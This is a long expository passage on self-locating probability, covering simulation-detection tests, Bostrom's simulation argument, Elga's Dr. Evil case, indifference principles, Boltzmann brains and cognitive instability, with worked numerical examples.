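These are cosmic rays, which are mostly protons and heavier nuclei from space. Protons above a certain energy collide with photons of the microwave background and lose energy, so few of them reach us from far away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts this cutoff at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues give 6 × 10²⁰.

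A grid with wider spacing would cut off cosmic rays at a lower energy than astronomers observe, so Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. Using the other figure for the cutoff would change this limit by a factor of about ten. They also derive limits from the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and from the strength of electromagnetism, but those are hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

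If the grid's spacing is close to the limit, the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much smaller, collisions with the microwave background remove the particles that would have revealed the grid. A search that finds no cubic pattern therefore excludes only grids with spacing near the limit. The Planck length is around 60 million times smaller than that limit, and a grid with a spacing anywhere in between could go undetected.

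A cubic pattern would not prove that we are in a simulation, since space might have a grid structure that nobody designed. If simulators are competent, the absence of a pattern is even weaker evidence that we are not in one. Physicists already use corrections that remove much of the grid's effect, and Beane and colleagues think all but the very earliest simulations would probably use them. Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a uniform grid, because covering the observable universe with one would waste an enormous amount of computing power.

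### A designer who edits the results

A test of this kind can detect a carelessly built simulation, so the weight of a null result depends on how common such simulations are. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone has a 10% credence that they are in a simulation and thinks one simulated person in a hundred would see a cubic pattern. Finding no pattern would lower their credence to about 9.9%. A better instrument could detect finer grids, but a null result from it would lower the credence much further only if many simulations had grids it could detect.

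No instrument could expose a simulation if its designer watched the experiments and hid any errors. Bostrom suggests that simulators could alter the readings and data files, edit the brains of people who had noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. The inhabitants would then have the same records and memories as if nothing had gone wrong. Reports of glitches don't help either, because people hallucinate and misremember whether or not they live in a simulation.

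The designer could also end the deception. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone, with a message that they are living in a computer simulation and can click for more information.

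## Turn the counts into a probability of being deceived

Suppose that most of the observers who share my available information are victims of a deception. It seems to follow that I probably am too. But the count describes the world, while the conclusion is about which of its inhabitants I am, so the inference needs another premise. The usual choice is an indifference principle, which tells me to give equal credence to being each of the observers who share my available information. If a possible world w contains D deceived observers of this kind and O ordinary ones, my credence in being deceived should be

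P(deceived) = Σ P(w) × D / (D + O)

where the sum runs over every world that my information allows. For example, suppose I have a credence of 60% in a theory on which 99 of every 100 such observers are deceived, and I think that none are if the theory is false. My credence in being deceived should then be about 59%.

### Dr. Evil and his copy

In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga defended the principle with a story about Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a fortress on the Moon. Dr. Evil receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has built a replica of the fortress and put an exact copy of him inside. The copy has the same experiences and apparent memories, and is reading the same message. The Force will torture the copy unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the copy or the original, which gives him a strong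 reason to surrender.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) explain in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that the principle applies to someone who is confident that their own world contains such duplicates, but not to a brain in a vat that merely might have existed. Elga therefore sharply distinguished imagining a deceived duplicate from learning that one exists.

He argued for the principle with a simpler case. Scientists copy a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version of the experiment, Al and the copy both wake up whatever the result. In another, only Al wakes after heads and only the copy wakes after tails. Whoever wakes in this other version knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the copy. Elga thinks his credence in heads should still be 10%, and that it should be the same for someone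 in the original version who learned that one of these two things was true. If p is that person's credence in being Al before he learns this, then

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)) = 0.1

which is true only if p is one half.

A critic can question the 10%. Someone who was already 90% confident of being Al would treat waking up as evidence for heads, and the formula would give heads a probability of 50%. Elga was also uneasy about what his principle implied. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his fortress with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender, unless the Force had made thousands of brains of its own.

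### Risk, ignorance and what counts as one world

The main objection is that ignorance does not justify a precise probability. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that people who adopt indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who bets on a fair coin faces a risk, because they know the chances. Dr. Evil knows of no chance process that made him one man or the other, so he may not know enough to justify a credence of exactly one half. Weatherson suggests an imprecise credence, which covers a range of values.

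Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, replies that a range such as 32% to 75% is as arbitrary as a single number. The least arbitrary range is 0 to 100%, but on the usual interpretation Dr. Evil would then be no more confident that two and two make four than that he is on the Moon. Builes also points out that if each man is fairly sure of being the one on the Moon, each expects the other to suffer, although they have the same evidence.

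Adlam argues in *Against Self-Location* (2024) that no way of setting such credences is rationally compelling, partly because of Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on whether one picks the chord's endpoints or its midpoint at random. Self-location involves similar choices. Suppose the Force puts the copy through the same minute nine times, wiping its memory after each, while Dr. Evil lives through that minute once. Dr. Evil's chance of being the copy is 50% if we count people and 90% if we count minutes.

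Builes accepts the principle but finds it ambiguous, because it tells us to be indifferent only between observers in the same world. Builes takes a world to be everything that exists. Presentists believe that only present things exist, while eternalists believe that past, present and future things are equally real. The principle therefore covers observers at other times only if eternalism is true.

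Suppose there is one room today, labelled 1, and there will be two tomorrow, labelled 1 and 2. Each has one occupant, and all three occupants are duplicates. An eternalist should have a credence of two thirds in being in a room labelled 1. For a presentist, whether it is today or tomorrow is a question about what exists, so the principle doesn't determine how likely each day is. A presentist who thinks the two days equally likely would have a credence of three quarters. If someone undecided between the views walks out and sees a 2 on their door, their credence in eternalism should rise from 50% to 57%. Builes accepts this, but people who doubt that a door label could be evidence about the nature of time will see it as a reason to reject the reformulation.

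Nearly all the Boltzmann brains in a long-lived universe would form in the distant future. An eternalist has to count them, while a presentist can hold that none of them exists. But the presentist then needs another reason to think that it is now early in the universe's history, since a brain in the distant future could also be a presentist.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Physical theories predict how many Boltzmann brains there are, but the number of simulated people depends on what civilisations choose to do. Bostrom's argument uses three quantities: the fraction f of human-level civilisations that become able to simulate their ancestors, the fraction g of those that do so, and the average number N of such simulations that each of them runs. If each simulation contains as many people as one real history, the fraction of people who are simulated is

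f × g × N / (f × g × N + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in 1,000 gets that far, and that one in 100 of those runs a million simulations. There are then ten simulated histories for every real one, and about 91% of all people (10/11) are simulated. If each of these civilisations ran only 1,000 simulations, about 1% of people would be simulated.

Bostrom thinks N could be enormous, given his estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do. The fraction of simulated people is then close to one unless f or g is close to zero. At least one of the following must therefore be true:

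1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach the stage at which they could run such simulations.
2. Almost none of those that reach it run them.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

This conclusion could be true even if we are not simulated, and in 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly between the three options. Someone who accepts the last option still needs an indifference principle to conclude that they are probably simulated. Bostrom compared this step to judging whether you carry a gene that has no noticeable effects. If you know what percentage of the population carries it and you haven't been tested, that percentage should be your credence that you carry it.

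Bostrom's argument goes further than the Dr. Evil case, because hardly any simulated people would have exactly my experiences. He requires only that nothing in my experience indicates whether I am simulated. A critic could therefore accept Elga's conclusion about exact duplicates and still refuse to count simulated people whose experiences differ from mine among the people I might be.

The argument creates a problem for anyone who accepts indifference but is sure they are not deceived. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) imagine that we begin to develop the technology to put people in vats and that it looks very likely to succeed. Someone who holds both views would have to be confident that something, such as a technical problem or the end of humanity, will stop it. It would be strange if they could predict this without examining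 the technology.

In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported a mistake in the original argument. The formula holds only if simulated histories contain as many people on average as real ones, but the civilisations that never run simulations might have much larger populations than the histories that others simulate. If the average real history had 100 times as many people as the average simulated one, the ten simulated histories in the example would contain only about 9% of all people. They proposed two repairs that both preserve the three-way conclusion. One is to assume that populations do not differ by a factor large enough to cancel out N.

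In *Simulation Expectation*, Teruji Thomas compares the expected numbers of simulated and unsimulated people. Suppose I am 90% confident that nobody ever simulates people, and 10% confident that there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one. The indifference principle gives me a credence of about 10% in being simulated. But the expected number of simulated people is 100,000 for every unsimulated one, so a rule that sets my credence in proportion to expected numbers makes it almost certain that I am simulated. Under that rule, replying that simulations probably don't exist is not enough to avoid the conclusion.

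Thomas also argues that running simulations ourselves would not necessarily raise the odds that we are in one. If simulated people rarely run their own simulations, perhaps because this would take too much of their hosts' computing power, then our running them would be evidence that we are not simulated.

### The inhabitants of Jupiter

Thomas's rule gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more observers, but treating oneself as a typical observer can reduce their weight. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) illustrates this with an example about Jupiter, to which Carroll adds numbers. Suppose biologists think there is a 50% chance that intelligent beings ("Jovians") live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and expect a trillion of them if there are any. There were about 6.6 billion humans in 2007. If I think of myself as a random draw from the intelligent beings in the Solar System,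 the probability that I would be human is about 0.65% if Jovians exist and 100% if they don't. Given that I am human, the probability that Jovians exist then falls from 50% to about 0.65%, even though nobody has looked for them.

Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy, because no process picked me at random from the inhabitants of two planets. They note that they are both human, yet it would clearly be wrong to multiply by the factor twice. They instead ask how probable a theory makes it that at least one instance of our data exists, so the number of Jovians makes no difference.

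That works for Jupiter but causes trouble in a very large universe, where almost every possible observation is made by someone. If some regions have a red sky and others a blue one, the probability that at least one observer sees red is nearly 1, and so is the probability that at least one sees blue. Don Page, in *Typicality Defended* (2007), insists that the probabilities a theory gives to all the possible data sets must add up to 1. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule they don't, and seeing a red sky is no evidence against a theory on which red skies are extremely rare.

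Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin's *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) describes a way to keep typicality without drawing conclusions about whether Jovians exist. The self-indication assumption gives a theory a higher prior probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. With H humans and J Jovians, this multiplies the odds in favour of Jovians by (H + J)/H. Discovering that I am human multiplies them by H/(H + J), which returns the odds to their original value.

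The assumption has its own problem, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists plan an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable.

### An assumption that no physical theory supplies

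In a later paper, *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), Srednicki and Hartle add a separate assumption about which observer one is. A physical theory can predict what will happen to every copy of our data, but not which copy is ours. To predict what we will see next, we also need a probability for being each copy. They call these probabilities a xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers, and treat the theory and the distribution as something to be tested together. Their longer paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), stresses that even a complete theory of the universe's dynamics and quantum state could not determine the distribution.

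An indifference principle assigns equal probability to each observer it covers, but one still has to decide which observers to include. Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* proposes using all of one's data, including every memory and every detail of one's surroundings. As Carroll applies this rule, I should consider only observers with exactly my data and assign them equal probability. This excludes the Jovians, since my data show that I am not one.

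The table applies four rules to Carroll's universe A, which is too short-lived to produce Boltzmann brains, and universe B, in which they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. I assume that both universes contain an ordinary observer with my data and that B also contains a great many Boltzmann brains with the same data.

| Rule | Which universe, starting from even odds? | If it is B, am I a fluctuation? |
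|---|---|---|
| I am a random draw from all observers | A, almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| The same, plus self-indication | B, almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| I am a random draw from observers with my data | Still even | Almost certainly |
| I am an ordinary observer | Still even | No |

The top row shows the standard argument against universes full of Boltzmann brains. Nearly all the observers in B see nothing like our orderly surroundings, so what we see favours A. Carroll notes that self-indication would cancel A's advantage, much as it does for Jupiter. But his calculation treats orderly surroundings as a sign that an observer is ordinary. If I also count the fluctuated observers who have exactly my data, self-indication makes B almost certain.

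Carroll prefers Neal's rule because people who use it don't draw conclusions about a universe from observers unlike themselves. But the rule doesn't solve the problem of Boltzmann brains, because anyone who follows it and accepts B on physical grounds should still conclude that they are almost certainly a fluctuation.

### Assuming that one is ordinary

Srednicki and Hartle allow a distribution that gives no probability to being a Boltzmann brain. They call it a working assumption, since all of science assumes that our records are reliable, and they think we can test it. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary observer with our data and many Boltzmann brains. With an even distribution over all of them, the theory predicts that our surroundings will almost certainly fall into disorder within seconds. If nothing strange happens in that time, the theory fails with the even distribution but passes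 with the assumption that we are ordinary.

Carroll replies that B also contains observers who seem to remember waiting a few seconds and seeing nothing strange, and that almost all of them are fluctuations too. The test therefore works only for people who trust their memory of the last few seconds. Most of us do, but someone who seriously believed they were in B would have no reason to.

Carroll also considers it cheating to assume that one is ordinary. Neal's rule selects observers by their data, whereas this assumption selects them by whether their data are accurate, which they can't check. Some of the fluctuated observers in B would be fooled only for a time, and Carroll sees no reason to deny in advance that we could be among them. There is also no clear boundary between observers fooled by chance and observers who drew the wrong conclusions from good data, and plenty of people have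 wildly inaccurate memories. He would instead reject theories that predict mostly Boltzmann brains, because such theories undermine themselves.

Dogramaci and colleagues examine a milder form of favouritism, which multiplies the credence given to being a deceived observer by a discount factor instead of excluding deceived observers. If the world contains one ordinary and one deceived observer and the factor is one tenth, my credence in being the ordinary one should be 10/11. The same factor would make little difference in universe B, where it would have to be smaller than about e^(−10¹²²) to offset the greater number of deceived observers.

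They take this seriously because the usual arguments for trusting one's own experience don't extend to other people's. I may be entitled to assume that my senses work, because I couldn't investigate anything otherwise. But that gives me no reason to think my duplicates' senses work, and indifference requires me to treat us all alike.

The discount has odd effects, though. Suppose I am about to open my eyes and know that the wall will look red. I think there is a 1% chance that it will look red only because of trick lighting. With a discount factor of one tenth, my credence in trick lighting should fall from 1% to about 0.1% when I open my eyes and see red. I could become more confident that the lighting is normal just by opening my eyes, even though I already knew what I would see.

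It is also hard to define which observers should be discounted. Discounting everyone whose experience doesn't match their surroundings would include someone who shines a red light on a white wall and knows that the wall is white. Discounting those whose good reasoning leads them to badly mistaken beliefs would be circular, because the rule is supposed to define good reasoning. Dogramaci and colleagues mention the option of favouring observers who live early in the universe's history, but they don't recommend it or claim to have a satisfactory account.

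### Putting induction before counting

Müller's Algorithmic Idealism rejects the question of which observer I am. If an ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain both have exactly my experiences and memories, conscious and unconscious, they contain the same pattern, which McQueen and Müller call a self state. On this view, I am the pattern, not any piece of matter that carries it. They compare asking which observer I am to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on my left hand or my right.

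One can still ask what will happen to me next. Under the theory's state-transition rule, if I am in state x now, the chance that I will be in state y next is the one an ideal method of prediction would calculate from x. This chance is objective and does not depend on belief, so it applies to an insect at the edge of a table even if the insect cannot believe anything.

The ideal method is algorithmic probability. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and suppose that coin tosses supply the program's bits. The algorithmic probability of a string of bits is, roughly, the probability that the computer's output will begin with that string. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so strings that a short program can produce are more probable. In the simplest version of the theory, states are strings that only ever get longer, and the chance that y comes next is

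P(y | x) = P(xy) / P(x)

where xy is x followed by y. If x is a long row of ones, a short program that prints ones forever produces x and predicts another one. To produce a row of ones that ends in disorder at some particular point, a program must also specify where the disorder begins. Specifying an arbitrary position among the first million takes about 20 bits, so disorder at that point is roughly a million times less probable than another one.

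My state contains far more regularity than a row of ones. A short program that accounts for it will describe something like a planet with stable laws, and the simplest continuation is more of the same. A Boltzmann brain that survives for a moment would instead experience sudden radiation and collapse. McQueen and Müller report that "business as usual" is therefore much more likely. This holds however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains, because the formula doesn't depend on their number. If this is right, cosmologists can't reject a theory for predicting too many Boltzmann brains.

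The choice of computer changes the numbers by at most a constant factor, however long the strings are. Müller also proves that, in the long run, observers who follow the rule can expect their experiences to look as though they came from an external world with simple laws. Even if all this is correct, orderly future experience would not show that my beliefs about my surroundings are true, because a brain in a well-run vat would have orderly experiences too.

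McQueen objects that the rule gives the probability that "you" will move from one state to another without explaining what "you" refers to. If selves exist in addition to the states and jump between them, a relative's self could jump into a state of collapse while you see the relative carry on talking, and you may then be talking to nobody. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them. In the ordinary view this is continuity in space and time, but abstract strings are not in space or time. There is a string for reading the next sentence, another for rereading this one and another for throwing the page away, and nothing makes one of them the continuation of you.

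Müller answers that the theory needs only states, not selves. If someone is duplicated repeatedly, all the resulting people are conscious, and the formula gives the chance of ending up as each. He compares this to quantum theory, which physicists use successfully while disagreeing about what its probabilities mean. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists can repeat an experiment and compare their results, whereas the chances in Algorithmic Idealism are often private to one observer. McQueen and Müller agree that this point needs more work.

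McQueen also objects that a Boltzmann brain's unconscious state, like that of the insect at the table's edge, might contain signs of its surroundings, for example in the outermost layers of cells. The ideal method would then predict collapse, and collapse would be likely. Müller could define the state to exclude these signs, but McQueen thinks that would be an arbitrary way to get the desired answer.

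Müller replies that such signs would nearly always be missing. If S measures entropy, the information that a brain A carries about its environment B is

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

Most Boltzmann brains form in the most disordered circumstances that allow a brain to exist. S(AB) is then close to its maximum, S(A) + S(B), so the mutual information I(A:B) is close to zero. Because the brain's state doesn't help to predict the disorder around it, the shortest description of what comes next is a complete list, which makes any particular disordered experience very improbable. An ordinary brain has interacted with an orderly planet for years, so its state does help to predict what it will see.

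This answers the objection for most brains, but it relies on what most Boltzmann brains are like, and the theory was supposed to make counting them irrelevant. The formula also needs the whole of x, and I know only the conscious part. To form a credence about my future, I need a probability for what the unconscious part contains, which the theory doesn't yet supply. McQueen and Müller accept that the step from chances to credences is unfinished, but they maintain that counting Boltzmann brains does not show that I should believe I am one.

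### A problem for any reasoner without a bias

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026) that the problem of Boltzmann brains has little to do with cosmology. They regard it as a case of a "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which data alone never favour one prediction over another.

Suppose an unknown rule assigns one of 19 values to each of the numbers from 0 to 18, and we have seen it assign 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. 19¹⁶ rules fit these observations, and for each possible value, exactly 19¹⁵ of them assign it to 0. Someone who gives every rule the same probability therefore learns nothing about the unseen cases, though most people would guess that the rule assigns 0 to 0. Past success at guessing doesn't help, because without a bias toward some rules, they have no reason to expect that success to continue.

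Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to an observer in four stages, each of which grants the observer more:

- An observer who knows nothing and treats all sequences of experience as equally likely should expect the order in its life to dissolve at once.
- An observer who knows the laws of physics, but treats all states of the universe as equally likely, believes in effect that it lives in a universe at equilibrium.
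- An observer who can also choose the laws, as long as entropy never decreases, is no better off. To record a measurement it must overwrite its memory, and that requires somewhere orderly to put the old contents.
- An observer who also starts with a gigabyte of known memory, much of it blank, can record about a gigabyte. It has no reason to infer any order beyond what it has recorded, so it could never conclude from some points of light that there are stars.

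All of this would be true even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains. The remedy is an inductive bias, which is a preference for some hypotheses before any data come in. Ebtekar and colleagues favour a bias towards short programs. They say that with such a bias, even observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will regard themselves as ordinary. They conclude that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological theory.

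The argument shows that everyone needs some bias, but that isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Builes's principle doesn't limit how I compare different worlds, so I could prefer worlds with simple laws and still be indifferent between the duplicates within each. Universe B has simple laws, but if I lived there, I would still conclude that I was probably a fluctuation.

To avoid this, the preference for short descriptions has to cover the observer's location as well. A rough calculation shows how that could work. Universe A has about 10⁹⁶ locations, each a cubic centimetre lasting one second, and the ordinary observers in B live in a similar stretch of space and time. Specifying one location takes about 320 bits, which gives an ordinary observer's location a weight of about 10⁻⁹⁶. All the later locations in B together have a weight of at most 1. If that weight is spread evenly, only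 about e^(−10⁶⁶) of it falls on places where a brain has formed. Ordinary observers then have far more weight than Boltzmann brains, despite being far fewer.

This rule gives unequal credence to duplicates in the same world, so anyone who accepts Elga's principle must reject it. It also favours observers who live early in the universe's history, although an observer can't tell from its own data whether it is one of them. Carroll objected to the assumption that we are ordinary for the same reason. Unlike that assumption, though, the rule isn't defined in terms of deception, and it uses a preference for short descriptions that its supporters already use to choose between theories.

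## Check whether the argument destroys its own evidence

Someone who starts from physics and counts observers may conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain never studied physics, and its apparent memories of lectures and telescopes formed by chance, so they aren't evidence about the world. Anyone who accepts the conclusion therefore seems to lose their reason for believing the theory that led to it. This alleged defect is called cognitive instability. A theory has it if the theory's being true would remove the reasons for believing it.

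Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares the problem to reading the time from a broken clock. If I believe it is 8:17 only because a clock shows 8:17, and then learn that the clock is displaying a random time, I can't remain confident that it is 8:17. Yet concluding that I am not a Boltzmann brain also seems unstable. I can then trust what I remember of astronomy, and if astronomy supports a universe with countless Boltzmann brains just like me, an indifference principle implies that I am probably one of them.

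### Looking at the sky again

Carroll imagines a conversation in which a scientist cites the microwave background as evidence against being a fluctuation. A colleague replies that the telescope detects only the radiation that enters it here and now. In a universe full of fluctuations, that radiation is far more likely to have come together by chance nearby than to have travelled from the Big Bang.

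The scientist then waits a second and looks again, since radiation that appeared by chance would not be expected to persist. The microwave background is still there, but the colleague replies, as Carroll did to Srednicki and Hartle, that the memory of waiting may also have arisen by chance. When the scientist finally protests that everything looks as it would to an ordinary observer, the colleague answers that most observers who would say so are fluctuations too.

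The physicist Jacques Distler thinks that waiting does settle the matter. In *Zombies* (2013), a blog post and the discussion below it, he lets ε be the probability that a Boltzmann brain survives the next microsecond and 1 − δ be my initial credence that I am one. If I am still here after n microseconds, my credence should be

P = εⁿ(1 − δ) / (δ + εⁿ(1 − δ))

Suppose δ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε is 10⁻¹⁰ (both figures are invented). I start out almost certain that I am a Boltzmann brain. After ten microseconds my credence that I am one is one half, and after eleven it is one in ten billion.

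The arithmetic is correct, but the colleague's reply applies here too. The calculation leaves out brains that have only just formed by chance, with an apparent memory of those eleven microseconds.

Mark Srednicki accepted the calculation but repeated that it can only test the cosmology and the even distribution of credence together. Distler would give up the even distribution, while Carroll would give up the cosmology. Srednicki leaned towards Distler but saw no compelling argument for either choice.

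### A prior close to zero

Carroll concedes we might be fluctuations with false memories. We couldn't collect evidence that would make this noticeably less probable, since the evidence might have fluctuated into our heads too. But he thinks taking the possibility seriously is "no way to go through life". He would give any cognitively unstable theory a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, because it seems unreasonable to give substantial credence to the idea that we have no right to give substantial credence to anything.

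This rule applies to the whole cosmological theory as well as to the claim that I am one of its Boltzmann brains. Carroll says that if a model implies that most observers with data like ours are fluctuations, cosmologists should modify it or find a better one.

Matthew Kotzen objected in 2021 that an unstable hypothesis need not have a low prior. His counterexample, as Maggiani reports in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, is a conspiracy that manipulates all my evidence, including any evidence about how it does so. I could never have good evidence for this hypothesis. But if it is reasonable in other respects and explains what I see, it may deserve more than a tiny credence, so instability alone doesn't exclude a hypothesis.

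Kotzen seems right about this. Carroll says one might reject such theories "if only on pragmatic grounds", but a practical reason for ignoring a possibility doesn't make it less probable.

Maggiani also describes an objection from a 2024 draft by Elga. Suppose people build a system of sensors that will create a multitude of deceived observers if a nuclear war starts, and make sure nobody creates such observers otherwise. Carroll's rule seems to give almost no credence to a future in which deceived observers are the majority. The builders could therefore be confident either that they had prevented nuclear war or that something would mysteriously stop them from completing the system, but neither is believable. Carroll could limit the rule to observers who arise by chance, but he would then have to explain why it matters how they arise.

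### A pill that scrambles labels

Elga argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines that you swallow a pill from a bottle you are fairly sure contains aspirin, and then read the label. It describes a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles. If you have taken Labelscramble, you can't trust your reading of the label, which was your only apparent reason for thinking you had taken it. If you haven't, you can trust your reading, so you should believe that you have.

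The way out is to ask how probable your experience was under each hypothesis you took seriously beforehand. Elga works through three versions.

In version 1, you were certain that the bottle had the right label, that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around and that your eyesight was otherwise perfect. You would never have seen this label after taking aspirin, but you might have seen it by luck after taking Labelscramble, so you should be certain that you took Labelscramble. Your eyes are unreliable but happen to be right this time. Your reason for thinking so, that nothing else could have produced the experience, doesn't depend on your being able to read labels.

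**Version 2.** You thought that many odd things might be going on, which Elga calls "fishy" hypotheses. For example, someone might have put the wrong label on the bottle, or the bottle might contain a different hallucinogen. Suppose there were 100 such hypotheses, including Labelscramble, each with a prior of 1 in 10,000, and that your experience had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under each of them but 1 in a billion if nothing odd was going on. You should now be about 99.99% sure that something is wrong. But that probability is split equally among the 100 hypotheses, so you should be only about 1% sure of Labelscramble.

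**Version 3.** You knew that a bottle with the wrong label always carries the label of some real drug, while Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are nearly always gibberish. If there are 20,000 drugs, a wrong label has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the one you see. Even with an alphabet of only 27 characters, the chance of seeing this exact label after taking Labelscramble is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. What you see therefore favours a wrong label over Labelscramble by nearly 10¹³⁹ to one, so seeing the name "Labelscramble" is almost conclusive evidence that you haven't taken it.

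In each version you reach a definite answer and then have no reason to abandon it. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

### Why an orderly experience counts against random brains

Version 3 resembles the Boltzmann case because chance can produce a far wider range of experiences than human life does. Elga credits this point to Don Page and to Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield.

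Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, supposes that there are N_O possible orderly observations, which any observer can have, and N_D disorderly ones, which only Boltzmann brains have. Theory T₁ predicts only ordinary observers. Theory T₂ adds a vastly larger number of Boltzmann brains, spread evenly over all the possible observations. My observation O is orderly, so its probability is 1/N_O under T₁ and about 1/(N_O + N_D) under T₂. Dividing one by the other gives

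P(O | T₁) / P(O | T₂) ≈ 1 + N_D / N_O

If there are 1,000 orderly observations and 999,000 disorderly ones, my observation favours T₁ by 1,000 to one. Someone who first thought T₂ was a hundred times more probable, perhaps because it is simpler, should now favour T₁ by ten to one. Adding more Boltzmann brains would hardly change this, because they add orderly and disorderly observations in the same proportion. Page concludes that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can reject these theories without a special rule about cognitive instability.

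Page treats me as a random draw from all observers, including those whose experience is chaotic, so the objection about the inhabitants of Jupiter applies here too. If Page's answer to that objection is right, observing order counts against a theory that predicts mostly chaos.

David Wallace reaches a similar result in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics* (2022). He distinguishes primary evidence, which supports a theory directly, from proximal evidence, which is the evidence we actually have, largely records and testimony. He argues that the apparent evidence for a self-undermining theory doesn't support it.

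For example, suppose a theory gives a certain pattern in the microwave background a probability of 90%, and a rival gives it 10%. The pattern itself would favour the theory by nine to one. But suppose the theory also implies that I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, equally likely to seem to remember any of a million patterns. The probability that I would seem to remember this pattern is then about one in a million under the theory and still about 10% under the rival, so my apparent memory favours the rival by about 100,000 to one.

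These calculations choose between theories. They don't show that I would be an ordinary observer if T₂ were true.

In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) argue that even if my evidence confirms that I have a vast number of Boltzmann duplicates, it does not confirm that I am one. On their view, I can believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains without undermining my evidence for it. This view requires them to reject the indifference principle.

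### The Boltzmann case with numbers

Elga takes no side on the indifference principle and considers what follows either way. If it is false, I can reasonably be confident that I am an ordinary human even if the universe contains many Boltzmann brains. Astronomical evidence can then support the claim that we live in such a universe, and nothing undermines that evidence.

If the principle is true, I can't be confident both that the universe is that large and that I am human. Elga names the two main hypotheses that remain:

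- *SmallHuman*: the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains, and I am an ordinary human.
- *LargeBB*: the universe is large enough to contain many Boltzmann brains, and I am one.

There are also fishy rivals, in which my evidence misleads me in some other way. Perhaps everyone I have met is an actor and all the science I have heard about is fake. I might be having a massive episode of insanity that only seems coherent, or I might be a brain in a vat run by alien scientists.

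The table multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability of E if that hypothesis is true. E is all my evidence, including the astronomy. The figures are invented. The astronomical evidence for a large universe is fairly strong in the first variant and extremely strong in the second.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of E, variant 1 | Final weight, variant 1 | Probability of E, variant 2 | Final weight, variant 2 |
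|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallHuman | 1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| LargeBB | 1 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Each of three fishy rivals | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁶ |

In the first variant, evidence for a large universe would be surprising if the universe were small, but my orderly experience would be even more surprising if I were a Boltzmann brain. The odds therefore favor SmallHuman over LargeBB by 10³⁰ to one, and I should conclude that the universe is small even though the astronomy seems to suggest otherwise. I don't then have to go back to believing in a large universe, because I have already taken the astronomy into account.

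In the second variant, LargeBB ends up ten billion times as probable as SmallHuman. But each of the fishy rivals ends up 10,000 times as probable as LargeBB, despite starting out a million times less probable. Each rival gets about a third of my credence, and LargeBB gets about one part in 30,000. As in Version 2 of the pill case, I should think that something is badly wrong without being confident about what it is.

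Elga also grants, for the sake of argument, something he considers wildly implausible, that my evidence is much more probable under LargeBB than under any rival. This would be true in the second variant if the probability of E under each fishy rival were reduced to 10⁻⁸⁰. I should then be almost certain that I am a Boltzmann brain, but Elga finds no instability even here. My reason would be that LargeBB made my experience more probable than any rival did, which doesn't require my memories to be accurate.

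This is a good answer to the worry about evidence, but Carroll also says that a fluctuated observer has no reason to trust its reasoning. A brain that formed a moment ago may only seem to remember comparing the hypotheses. According to Maggiani, Elga's 2024 draft extends the method to doubtful memories. On this approach, I should treat as evidence only the fact that my memory has produced certain claims, and leave open whether they are true. It is hard to see how the method could extend to reasoning as a whole, because applying it requires reasoning. If the worry about reasoning is sound, it threatens only someone who has become confident in LargeBB, and Elga thinks the evidence is very unlikely to justify that confidence.

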